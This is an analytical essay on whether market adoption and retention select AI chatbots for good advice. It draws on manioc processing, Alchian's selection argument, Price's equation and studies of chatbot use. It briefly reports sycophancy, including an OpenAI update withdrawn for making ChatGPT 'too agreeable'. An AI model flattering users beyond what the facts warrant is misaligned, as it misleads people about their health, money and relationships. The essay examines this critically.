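# Whether user adoption and engagement filter AI advice for quality

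## How outcomes filter customs, and the same claim made for AI products

A custom is a way of doing things that people learn from those around them and pass on. Many customs work even though nobody who follows them can say why. One argument for trusting them anyway is that people who did things badly fared badly, so the practices still in use after generations are the ones that served their followers. The same argument can be made for AI chatbots, which people now consult about their health, money and marriages. Few users could say how a model arrives at its advice, but if many people adopt a product and keep using it, perhaps they have already tested its advice for everyone else.

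Both defences rely on a selection filter, a process that keeps some variants and drops others. A variant's survival is evidence that it met the filter's criterion, but that criterion can be narrow. A sieve, for example, sorts grains by size, so we can learn nothing about their taste from which ones remain in it. The question for AI advice is what the market selects for.

### How selection acts on customs

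The theory of cultural evolution borrows three ideas from biology: variation, selection and retention. Customs vary because people copy imperfectly, improvise and forget. Selection occurs when some versions gain more followers than others. Retention means that learners copy the surviving version closely enough for it to last (for products the word has another meaning, given below). Humans seem well equipped for copying. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reviews the experiments in *The Secret of Our Success*, a chapter of which is excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Children and adults who watch someone open a puzzle box copy even the steps that seem to do nothing, both when they are alone and after being told explicitly to leave such steps out.

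Outcomes filter customs in two ways. In the blunter one, followers of a bad custom die, fail or lose influence, and the custom disappears with them. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019) quotes Henrich's example from the Highlands of New Guinea, where a group that raises many pigs can use them to form alliances, repay debts and obtain wives. Such a group grows through births and newcomers, and large groups do better in war. Its way of keeping pigs spreads as the group does, even if nobody has compared it with other methods.

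The other way is that people copy those who visibly do well. This is faster because it doesn't require anyone to die, but the copier usually can't tell which habit produced the success. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex Abridged (2019), Henrich lists off-season training, sleep, a prayer before the game and a taste for carrots as possible explanations for a basketball star's scoring. A learner who can't tell which of these matter does best to copy broadly. Useless habits therefore spread along with useful ones, and useless remedies can survive as customs too.

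### Bitter manioc

Henrich's main example is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root also known as cassava. It grows well on poor soil, partly because it is poisonous to insects and other pests. According to an article in The Conversation, the plant's cells hold two substances, linamarin and linamarase, which react and release cyanide when chewing or crushing damages the cells. Linamarin, a sugar compound that contains cyanide, first turns into cyanohydrins, which then turn into hydrogen cyanide, a gas that escapes into the air. To make manioc safe, a cook has to complete this whole process before anyone eats it.

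The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process cassava over several days. They start by scraping and grating the roots. Grating is important because it crushes them, and *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* reports that crushing is the most effective step against linamarin, because it breaks the cell walls and lets the enzyme that breaks down linamarin reach it. Washing then separates the pulp into liquid, fibre and starch. The women boil the liquid and drink it once boiling has driven off the hydrogen cyanide. They leave the fibre and starch for two more days, during which most of the remaining poison disappears, before baking them. The work takes up about a quarter of a woman's day.

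Henrich imagines a self-reliant mother who decides that the purpose of this procedure is to remove the bitter taste. She drops steps one by one and finds that a much shorter process, perhaps only boiling, removes it. Nobody vomits or has stomach pains, and she has more time for her children. But boiling alone leaves enough cyanide in bitter varieties to cause chronic poisoning, and years or decades later her family begins to develop goitres, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs.

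It is hard to see how she could have found this out for herself. She has probably never met anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the full procedure works. The food tastes fine, so tasting it would wrongly suggest that it is safe. Even in a village where many people had swollen necks, those who had eaten the same root for years without trouble would have little reason to blame it. Henrich concludes that selection over generations produced a procedure that no single person could have found, and that people who followed it on faith did better than those who thought it through.

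That history is an inference from the result. Anthropologists have observed a recipe that removes cyanide and a population without signs of chronic poisoning, but nobody recorded families who skipped the two-day wait, fell ill and lost their followers. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin looked for a simpler explanation and wrote to Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich uses. She replied that the wait lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman made her bread. The laborious early steps also have obvious benefits, since they end the bitterness and the immediate sickness. On this account, cooks had a visible reason for every step. People may also have had visible reasons for choosing a toxic crop. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a chapter on Tukanoan farming, points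 to the higher yields of the toxic varieties.

Mercier and Morin concede that the custom itself may have produced the taste for sour bread, and they suggest testing this with a tasting by people from several cultures. But if they are right that cooks were selecting for flavour rather than safety, the bread is safe by coincidence, because the two days that produce the flavour also remove the last of the poison.

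Researchers have documented people shortening such a procedure in at least one place. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, describes villages in the Bandundu region, where women used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. After a new highway connected the region to Kinshasa in 1975, traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked ones broke up on the road. Soaking times then fell further, often to one or two nights. Of 50 women interviewed, 58% gave the wish to sell more cassava as a reason for shortcuts. Earlier work had found an association between these shortcuts and konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses both legs. In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, where everyone treated four nights as the minimum, there were no reports of konzo.

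The researchers also had two local women prepare flour by three of the shortcuts, and compared the results with a safe level of 10 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram. Whole roots soaked for one night gave flour with 115 milligrams on average. Roots soaked for one night and pounded into small pieces before drying gave 26, but roots pounded the same way after two nights of soaking gave 185. The extra night left more poison, apparently because the softer roots dried so fast that the linamarin stopped breaking down halfway. A cook who assumed that longer soaking was safer would have been wrong, which strongly supports Henrich's claim that the procedure is opaque to the person carrying it out.

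The Zaire study supports the rest of his account less well. The women knew that short soaking could make people sick within hours, and health workers had told them of the suspected link with konzo. They took the risk because they were poor and needed cash. In Bas-Zaire, long soaking may have persisted partly because the local staple, a steamed paste, cannot be made from hard roots. The case shows how much harm losing a custom can do, but not that such harm created the custom.

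### What the filter depends on

Whatever the true history of manioc bread, the filter that Henrich describes depends on two features of life in a small farming society.

One condition is that the people who follow a custom bear its outcome. A Tukanoan cook and her children eat the bread she makes. Trade weakened this link in Bandundu, where traders demanded firmer roots but the growers' own families ate the short-soaked roots in the dry season. Urban consumers reported no toxic effects, which the researchers thought was probably because part of the poison breaks down in storage and transport. Some traders later refused roots soaked for only one or two nights, but they complained about quality, not paralysis.

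A custom also has to stay the same long enough for slow outcomes to affect whether people keep it. If chronic poisoning takes twenty years to appear and a recipe changes every five, people will be cooking something else by the time they fall ill, and their illness won't show whether the current recipe is safe.

Even where both features are present, the filter can be very slow. The body can't absorb a vitamin in maize unless the cook treats it with lime, which the ancient Mexicans did with burnt seashells. As Slate Star Codex Abridged recounts, the Spanish conquerors took the crop without the treatment, and Europeans and Americans then ate untreated maize for some four hundred years, even though they bore the outcome themselves. Three million Americans fell ill, according to official statistics, and up to a hundred thousand of them died. The remedy came from scientists who identified the missing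 vitamins in 1937. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that in Bandundu, too, shortcuts remained common during heavy trading or drought long after the highway opened, and that konzo affected up to 20% of people in certain villages. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes lower cognitive performance even in children without konzo, which a family would hardly trace to its food.

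Passing a filter is evidence only of the quality the filter selects for. An objection to Henrich on the University of Notre Dame page is that cultural evolution may favour traditions that help people survive and reproduce, without favouring those that are truer, kinder or more pleasant.

### From customs to markets

The economist Armen Alchian applied the same idea to business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He observed that managers cannot maximise profit in any useful sense, because every action has a range of possible results and they cannot foresee which one will occur. The market still sorts firms, because those that make a profit continue and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck lay behind their choices. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only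 the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them far-sighted, although none of them knew where the petrol was. Firms also imitate whatever visible successes have in common. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Alchian cautioned against inferring too much from survival. Profit goes to those who do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Luck can also last a long time. Suppose two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping only when the winner of the first toss had lost the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a firm's age is weak evidence of merit unless we know how many firms started. Trial and error leads toward the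 best option only if people can compare the results of different trials, which a changing environment prevents.

Alchian's argument concerns which firms survive. Unless something connects a firm's profit with the good it does the buyer, the argument does not show that customers are better off.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) links continued use of ChatGPT to how much it helps people. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got done what they came for. It does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and subscribe for the long term, and concludes, "Our goals are aligned with yours." The post states the claim plainly, but it is a firm's account of its own incentives and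 offers no supporting data.

Adoption, engagement and retention are easy to confuse. Adoption is the decision to start using a product, as when a man thinking of leaving his job to open a café installs a chatbot because a colleague recommended it. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or days active. If he sends forty messages about the café in one weekend, those messages count as engagement. Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. If a hundred people installed the chatbot in the same week as he did and thirty still open it three months later, retention is 30%. A company can measure all three from its own records.

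User welfare and advice quality are harder to count. User welfare is how well the user's life goes by the standards he holds on reflection, as distinct from what he clicks or approves in the moment. He may enjoy a weekend of planning his business with a chatbot and still, on reflection, care more about paying the mortgage and seeing his children in the evening. Advice quality is how much better or worse off he is for following the advice than he would have been without it. A warning that keeps him from signing a ruinous lease is good advice, even if it annoys him. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, as when the chatbot calls his business plan excellent although the rent exceeds any plausible revenue.

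With these terms the argument for trusting a popular AI product has five premises:

1. AI products differ in advice quality.
2. Users can tell which products advise them well.
3. Users stay with the products that advise them well and leave those that do not.
4. Companies keep the versions that retain users and drop the others.
5. All this happens before the product changes, so that the version on sale now is the version that users have tested.

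The conclusion is that a widely used, long-used product gives good advice.

The argument is reasonable and doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. But it depends on every premise, and products with better advice must also tend to gain more users, since selection raises average quality only under that condition. Alchian's race suggests that the winner may be better than its rivals without being good. The argument can show that the winner is good only if "leave" includes giving up AI advice altogether when it does more harm than having none.

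The biggest difference from the manioc case is that the market argument relies on users' judgement, rather than sickness and death, to filter out bad practices. A family that ate badly prepared manioc fell ill whether or not it knew the cause, and the illness itself left fewer people following the bad recipe. People who copied a healthy neighbour had to recognise health, but they did not have to judge each step. A café owner who goes bankrupt on bad AI advice bears the loss himself, and the product is unaffected unless he connects the loss with the advice and stops using it.

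AI products also differ from customs in how long they stay the same. A recipe for manioc bread can stay much the same for generations, while a company can replace the model behind a familiar name without the user doing anything. According to OpenAI's post, an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT "too agreeable", and the company withdrew it. Someone who kept using ChatGPT throughout that year therefore took advice from at least two versions of it.

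## What is selected when people choose an AI product

The man with the café plan installed his chatbot because a colleague recommended it. He may keep it because it writes good emails to suppliers, is free and was easy to find on his phone. When he asks it whether to sign the lease, he gets that product's advice, although advice played no part in his choice. An AI assistant bundles price, speed, manner, coding skill and advice on money or marriage, so a user who wants one part has to take the rest. People can therefore choose carefully among assistants without considering the quality of their advice.

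### How much of the use is advice

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and none of the seven read the messages. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages fell under "practical guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice, brainstorming, and health and fitness. Writing and looking up information made up about 24% each. Programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

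How much of this counts as advice depends on the definition. In a second classification, 49% of messages were "asking", a category that includes questions about last year's inflation rate and about which health plan to choose. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* takes the high ratings of these messages as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. But many are only requests for a fact, and tutoring alone makes up over a third of practical guidance. If only messages about relationships or personal reflection count as advice, the share is about one in fifty. A user with average habits would judge the product almost entirely on other uses.

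A small share of messages can still involve many people. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only about half of the adults used chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of users.

The shares also vary with place and method. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that messages expressing views or feelings had grown to about a fifth of conversations in each country, and that the standard categories hide local uses such as health questions, religious questions and self-reflection. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts practical guidance at 14.7% of conversations, against 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. The Australian figure comes from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed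 to make public, and people may well keep personal questions out of it.

The bundle also grows after the user has chosen it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. (The second figure is a running total, so it could not fall.) New features also seem to increase use. Chatterji and colleagues saw multimedia requests spike in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image tools, and then settle above their old level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts such requests at 7.8% of messages after another image release in April 2026. Someone who signs up to make a birthday card may ask about chest pains six months later, and her decision to adopt the product was not a test of the medical advice she gets.

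### Why people choose one assistant over another

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users of seven assistants how much each of nine reasons had mattered in their choice. ChatGPT attracted people by its interface, Anthropic's Claude by the quality of its answers, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek by word of mouth, and xAI's Grok by its policy on what it will discuss. The inclusion of answer quality gives the market argument some support. But none of the nine reasons concerned what happened after a user followed an answer, and none of the six uses that respondents rated was personal advice. The sample was also small and unusual. It consisted of 388 people, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five of those who reported their habits used an assistant daily.

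Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed a broader group of 1,999 American users in June 2026. (Zou works at Profound, a company in the industry.) ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of them, Google's Gemini of 25% and Claude of 7%, but for coding Claude's share was 33% and ChatGPT's 39%. So people do choose an assistant for how well it suits the task, at least for coding. Experience also affected trust. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of the people who knew of it and didn't use it. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini depended less on experience, since more than half of the people who knew of them but had never used them ranked them that high.

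Some people's choice of AI product has little to do with its answers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of AI users on Android phones use Gemini, against 49% on iPhones, and attributes the gap to default placement. Owners of the two phones differ in other ways, but Gemini's advice is no better on Android. Zou found that only 28% of paying users of Microsoft's Copilot bought the plan themselves, while the others got it from an employer or school.

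People also leave AI products on principle. According to PYMNTS, many users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Claude reached the top of the American App Store that month, after Anthropic had publicly declined a similar contract. These users may have chosen wisely, but a company's decisions about military contracts are not evidence of how well its product gives advice on, for example, a lease.

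YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) gives more favorable evidence that adoption filters for quality. ChatGPT and Gemini ranked first and second both when recent AI users named the tool they liked most and when they judged which tools were accurate, as one would expect if people chose for accuracy. But people rated brands they may never have used, and the accuracy scores partly reflect how well known a brand is. Claude's score, the share calling it accurate minus the share calling it inaccurate, was 14.4 among all AI users and 24.3 among those who had heard of it.

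### The covariance condition

Whether such choices improve the average advice is partly a matter of arithmetic. In *Nature*, George Price (1970) published an equation for how the average of a trait changes when some members of a population leave more descendants than others. He noted that the same reasoning applies outside genetics. For example, if students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it.

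For assistants, we need three numbers for each product: its share of users, the quality of its advice, and its growth factor, which is the number of users at the end of a period divided by the number at the start. The average quality that users receive is the sum of each share times each quality. To find a product's new share, multiply its old share by its growth factor and divide by the average growth factor. Work out the average quality again with the new shares, subtract the old average, and the result simplifies to:

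change in average quality = covariance of growth and quality ÷ average growth

The covariance is the average of growth times quality, minus average growth times average quality, with each AI product weighted by its share. It is positive if better assistants tend to grow faster, negative if worse ones do, and zero if growth and quality have no linear relation. Because average growth is always positive, the sign of the covariance alone determines whether average quality rises or falls. The covariance condition is the requirement that the covariance be positive for average quality to rise.

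Suppose three assistants start with equal numbers of users, and the quality of each assistant's advice stays constant. The best advisor is slow and expensive, and the worst is free and comes preinstalled on users' phones.

| Assistant | Advice quality | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| B | 6 | 1.10 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 4 | 1.20 | 33.3% | 36.4% |

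Average quality starts at 6. Growth times quality averages (8.0 + 6.6 + 4.8) ÷ 3, or about 6.47, while average growth times average quality is 1.10 × 6, or 6.60. The difference, about −0.13, is the covariance of growth and quality. Dividing it by the average growth of 1.10 gives a change of −0.12, so average quality falls to about 5.88, even though every user chose freely and may have got what she was looking for. If the same growth factors held for ten periods, average quality would fall to about 4.9.

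If A instead has the growth factor of 1.20 and C has 1.00, average quality rises to about 6.12, and the filter works as its defenders say. The total number of users grows by 10% in both cases, so someone who knew only that the market was growing and which assistant was growing fastest could not tell whether advice was getting better or worse.

Price also wrote the equation in terms of a slope. He suggested plotting growth against the trait and checking whether the line through the points has an appreciable slope. In the first example, growth is 0.05 lower for each extra point of quality. The slope can't be derived from the equation, which Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, calls a mathematical tautology, true of any population. Testing whether the condition holds for AI advice would require measuring both growth and advice quality for the same products,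 which surveys of why people like an assistant don't do.

The same mathematics separates what users select from what comes along with it. Breeders have long dealt with this problem, since selecting animals for one trait also changes others. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* explains that the response of a trait depends partly on selection for other traits that vary together with it. If an assistant's growth depends on advice and convenience, the covariance of growth and advice has two parts:

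(effect of advice on growth × variance of advice) + (effect of convenience on growth × covariance of convenience and advice)

Each effect is the extra growth from one more point of convenience or advice quality, with the other held fixed. Suppose A, B and C score 4, 6 and 8 for convenience. If each point of convenience adds 0.05 to the growth factor and advice quality adds nothing, we get the growth factors in the table. In this example, users select for convenience, and bad advice spreads because the more convenient products give worse advice.

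Suppose instead that users also care about advice, so that each point of advice quality adds 0.02 to growth. With average growth unchanged, the three factors become 1.04, 1.10 and 1.16, and average quality still falls, to about 5.93. Evidence that users value good advice, or that some leave over bad advice, is therefore not enough to show that average quality will rise, because other influences on growth may outweigh that effect. Bundling can also raise average quality. If the most convenient assistants happened to give the best advice, average quality would rise even if no user could tell good advice from bad.

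All of this assumes the products don't change. Price's full equation, which Frank derives, has a second term for changes within each variant. If all three companies improved their advice by half a point during the period, average quality would rise from 6 to 6.38, even though users' choices lowered it by 0.12. Yearly improvement in assistants is therefore weak evidence that users are choosing the better ones.

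### Rare and severe harm

A product's growth factor is the share of users it keeps plus the new users it gains for each existing one. Suppose an assistant keeps 80% of its users from one quarter to the next. A new version then gives one user in 1,000 disastrous advice, and all of those users recognise the cause and leave. Even under this generous assumption, retention falls by only 0.1 percentage point, to 79.9%. If the new version also has a slightly more pleasing manner, which keeps two extra users in every 1,000, retention ends at 80.1%, so the harmful version keeps more users than the one it replaced.

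PYMNTS cites an estimate of 1.1 billion monthly ChatGPT users, so one in 1,000 would be 1.1 million people.

Retention also doesn't measure how badly users were harmed. A user who leaves after losing his savings lowers it by as much as one who leaves because he dislikes the new design. Average advice quality does depend on the size of the harm. Suppose 999 users each gain one unit of benefit and one user loses 2,000. The average effect is about −1, so the product does more harm than good, but 999 of the 1,000 users have reason to stay.

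Publicity could increase each case's effect on retention. If every harmed user's story drove away ten other users, retention would fall by 1.1 points, and a pleasing manner might not make up for that loss. The reaction to OpenAI's defence deal suggests that news can drive away many users. But that deal was a single public decision, whereas a bad answer about a mortgage comes in a private conversation, and the user may never mention it.

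Harm from a flawed custom, such as a poor way of processing manioc, falls on the small group that follows it. In the villages that konzo hit hardest, a household of ten might have two paralysed members. It would lose much of its labour, and its neighbours could see that something was wrong.

Frank shows how to split selection into selection between groups and selection within them, which helps explain the difference. If everyone in a village prepares manioc the same way, recipes differ only between villages, and a bad recipe can weaken a whole village relative to its neighbours. But people who use good and bad AI assistants live on the same streets, so no street does visibly worse than the next, and the harmed users of a product are mostly strangers to one another. Selection between villages would be no better at removing a harm that struck one person in 1,000 at random, since most villages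 of 200 people would have no cases. It has an advantage when a bad practice hurts a large part of the group that follows it.

### What could make the covariance positive

Defenders of the market usually argue that AI users can easily go elsewhere. Awan and colleagues found that 82% of the people they surveyed used at least two assistants, and they call switching costs negligible. The general public also seems to use more than one. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), only about half of adults use any chatbot, but the shares for individual chatbots add up to 116% of adults, so the average user has tried at least two. Some companies also help people leave a rival. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the software around coding assistants, describes how OpenAI's Codex can import a user's past sessions and settings from Anthropic's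 Claude Code.

People can try a second assistant without coming to rely on it, however. Zou found that four in five users had tried one, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, stuck with one assistant for his hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come to it from a competitor. They attribute the difference to habit, but people who have already left one product may be harder to please.

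Even free and effortless switching would not ensure that better products grow faster, because it widens the gaps between growth factors without changing which products grow. If the factors in the first example spread out to 0.90, 1.10 and 1.30, average quality falls to 5.76 instead of 5.88. With the order reversed, it rises to 6.24. Easier switching therefore makes average quality rise faster if the covariance is already positive and fall faster if it is negative.

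The defence is stronger when people use several assistants. If they bring their code to one product and their money questions to another, each task has its own shares and growth factors, and a product's skill at coding no longer increases the use of its financial advice. Claude's share of coding shows that this happens for at least one task. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also found heavy use of several models within the same coding apps on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. But the paper reports that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from earlier Sonnet models, which looks more like upgrading within a brand than comparing brands.

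For money questions, at least, some users can compare assistants. PYMNTS reports that 66% of its respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini, so at least a fifth used both. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini and asked it to find supporting evidence. Such checks may protect the person who makes them. They improve the average quality of the advice people get only if people then move their money questions to the assistant that advises better, so that better advice increases an assistant's growth in use for those questions.

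Business buyers could select for quality. A firm that buys for thousands of employees can test assistants on questions to which it knows the answers, and choose the most accurate. Ordinary users might also benefit if they use the same model, because a model that reads commercial contracts correctly will probably make fewer mistakes with a tenant's lease. This argument is good where bad advice comes from factual error, but weaker where the user needs to hear something unwelcome, because a test of accuracy doesn't measure whether the assistant will say it.

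Businesses also make up a small share of users. In Zou's survey, 7% of ChatGPT users had a plan through work or school, as did 6% of Gemini's, 11% of Claude's and 20% of Copilot's. If such buyers made up 10% of each assistant's users in the first example, and favoured good advice as strongly as everyone else favours convenience, the growth factors would be 1.02, 1.10 and 1.18, and average quality would fall to 5.90 instead of 5.88. With preferences of that strength, businesses would have to make up half of all users before the average stopped falling. But they may pay more per person than consumers, and a company that improved its model to please them could improve everyone's advice. In Price's full equation, that gain would belong to the second term, as a change within the product, rather than to selection by users.

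## Whether users can tell good advice from bad

The second premise of the market argument is that users can tell, at least afterwards, whether a chatbot advised them well. A firm can test assistants on questions it can already answer, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a new job doesn't know the answer. If she also can't judge the advice later, good advice won't help a product keep her, and advice quality will rise or fall with what else the product offers.

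### What a buyer can check, and when

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods, such as a dress, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as a tin of tuna, which she can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which a buyer can't judge reliably even after using them. One of its examples was the removal of an appendix. Recovery feels the same whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so the patient can't tell from it whether he needed the operation.

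Advice can belong to any of these categories. Code is close to a search good, because a programmer can run it before relying on it. A recipe is an experience good that takes an evening to test. A diagnosis is mostly a credence good. If a chatbot tells a man that his headache comes from tension and the headache goes away, the diagnosis may still have been wrong, because most headaches go away. The result of a pension choice appears thirty years later and also reflects the stock market, his salary and changes in the law. Advice on whether to leave a partner may never be testable, because the person who leaves doesn't find out how staying would have gone.

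A single answer can also have some qualities that users can judge and others that they can't. Code that runs may contain a security hole that nobody notices for years. Similarly, the manioc cooks Henrich describes could taste bitterness but not a poison that acts slowly.

### Why a user's own results can mislead her

To judge a piece of advice, users would have to compare what happened after they followed it with what would have happened otherwise, which they can't see. This matters most for problems that tend to improve by themselves. People ask about back pain when it is at its worst, so most of them will feel better a week later whatever they do. If 90 people in 100 recover within a week without help and 95 recover with good advice, a useless assistant will have 90 satisfied users in every 100 and an excellent one will have 95, none of whom can know whether they are among the five the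 advice helped.

Chance also makes assistants harder to compare. Suppose that decisions based on assistant A's advice turn out well 70% of the time, those based on B's advice turn out well 50% of the time, and a user makes five decisions with each. There is about a 16% chance that B will look better to her and a 20% chance that the two will tie. A single user can therefore easily be wrong, but across many users selection would still favor A, because about 64% of them would see A do better. Errors that vary at random from user to user slow selection but do not reverse it.

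This defence works for questions that come up often, such as what to cook. But few people make five comparable decisions about a pension or a marriage, and the results can take so long to appear that the user has already changed assistants. The defence also fails when all users err in the same direction, because adding more users doesn't cancel out such errors.

### How useless remedies keep a good name

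Doctors and patients have often been wrong about the same treatments. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and patients kept coming. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) proposes that such treatments survive because people who improve talk about their treatment more than people who don't.

One study compared about 1,900 Amazon reviews, most of them of a book on the Atkins diet, with clinical data. Among reviewers who had dieted for about six months, 93% reported losing 10 kilograms or more. In a clinical trial of the same diet, 27% of participants lost that much. The trial participants met a dietitian every week for the first eight weeks, so people who only bought the book probably lost less.

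The other reviews were of four herbal or vitamin products for fertility, which the researchers assumed had little effect. Of the reviewers who had used one for about a month, 53% said they were pregnant. The comparison group came from a German study of women who had no known fertility problems and had learned to time intercourse for their most fertile days. Only 38% of them conceived in the first cycle.

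Fake reviews are an unlikely explanation, because they would probably cluster around a new edition or a paid campaign, and the gap for the diet book was about equally large from 1996 to 2012. A better objection is that part of the gap may come from people quitting the diet rather than from people not posting reviews. Someone who reviews six months of dieting has usually kept it up for six months, while the trial probably also weighed women who had stopped following the diet. Either way, a buyer who relies on the reviews will expect too much.

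Weight is easy to measure, so each dieter had a good idea of how hers had changed, but that information did not reach the next buyer. Even an experience good can therefore have a misleading reputation if newcomers depend on what earlier users choose to tell them.

The researchers then tested whether the distortion was large enough to change decisions. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants read three reviews of each of two diet books and said which diet they would begin. One book came with typical Amazon reviews. The other came with reviews that the researchers had selected and edited to match the clinical results and the satisfaction that dieters report in a long-term study. Participants strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews. They still did when both sets of reviews claimed similar weight loss and differed only in how positive they were. When the reviews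 were equally positive and differed only in the kilograms lost, participants had no preference. The researchers acknowledge that real dieters might pay more attention to the kilograms.

One might expect selective reporting to flatter all remedies equally and leave the best one on top. The paper's mathematical model shows why it may not. Let d(x) be the share of users who have outcome x, and f(x) the probability that a user with that outcome tells others about it, which rises as outcomes get better. For a list of possible outcomes, a newcomer then hears of an average outcome of

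sum of x · d(x) · f(x) ÷ sum of d(x) · f(x)

Suppose two remedies each cure half of their users. The other half get no relief from remedy P and partial relief from remedy Q. If a cure is worth 10 points, partial relief 4 and no relief 0, the true averages are 5 for P and 7 for Q. Now suppose that half of the cured users tell others about their result, along with a fifth of the partly relieved and one in fifty of those who got no relief. For every 100 users, P produces 25 reports of a cure and one of no relief, an average of 9.6. Q produces 25 reports of a cure and 10 of partial relief, an average of 8.3. P gets the better reputation because users who got no relief rarely tell anyone.

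De Barra and colleagues prove that for any remedy, there is a hypothetical remedy that is strictly worse but would look better under this kind of reporting. The proof doesn't establish how often real remedies are related in this way.

Recommendations of AI products have the same weakness. The colleague who recommends a chatbot may be the one whose salary negotiation went well, while another who followed its advice and annoyed his manager has little reason to mention it.

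Bad remedies can also spread without anyone praising them. In a model by Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, sick people use a remedy where others can see it, and other sick people copy it without knowing how well it works. In the simplest version, a user stops displaying the remedy when he recovers, gives up on it or dies. If we ignore the few deaths, the number of people whom each user converts is

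converts per month of display ÷ (monthly rate of recovery + monthly rate of giving up)

Suppose a user converts one other person to a remedy for each month they are seen using it. Users of a useless remedy recover at the natural rate of 0.5 a month (an average illness of two months) and give up on the remedy at a rate of 0.2 a month. Each user converts 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4 others, so the remedy spreads. A good remedy raises the recovery rate to 1.5 a month and lowers the rate of giving up to 0.05. Each user then converts 1 ÷ (1.5 + 0.05), or about 0.65 others, and the remedy dies out because people get well before many others have seen them use it.

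The result depends on how patient people are. If users gave up on the useless remedy at a rate of 1.5 a month, each would convert only 0.5 others, fewer than a user of the good remedy does. Good remedies also do better in the model when people continue the treatment after they recover, and when an illness keeps coming back, because someone who recovers quickly then displays the remedy again at the next bout.

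Tanaka and colleagues assume in their model that people can't tell how well a remedy works for others. They defend this by listing what an observer would need to know: whether the other patient had the same condition, whether that patient would have recovered anyway, and whether the remedy would work as well for the observer. They contrast medicine with ways of finding food, where anyone can see how much a method brings in. They also concede that if people strongly preferred remedies that worked, only those would spread. The model therefore shows what can happen if users can't judge advice, but it isn't independent evidence that they can't.

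The model only partly fits AI advice. People bring one problem after another to the same chatbot, which favours good advice, and most conversations are private. But the model still applies in that a couple who keep quarrelling will consult the chatbot, and mention it to their friends, for longer than a couple who made up after the first evening.

### Trials of AI advice

A randomised trial can supply the comparison that a user lacks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies or interests. (Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.)

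Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. People didn't seem to be more careful when more was at stake. They reported following over 60% of the advice that a language model had graded as high-stakes, and about the same share of the advice on problems they themselves called very severe.

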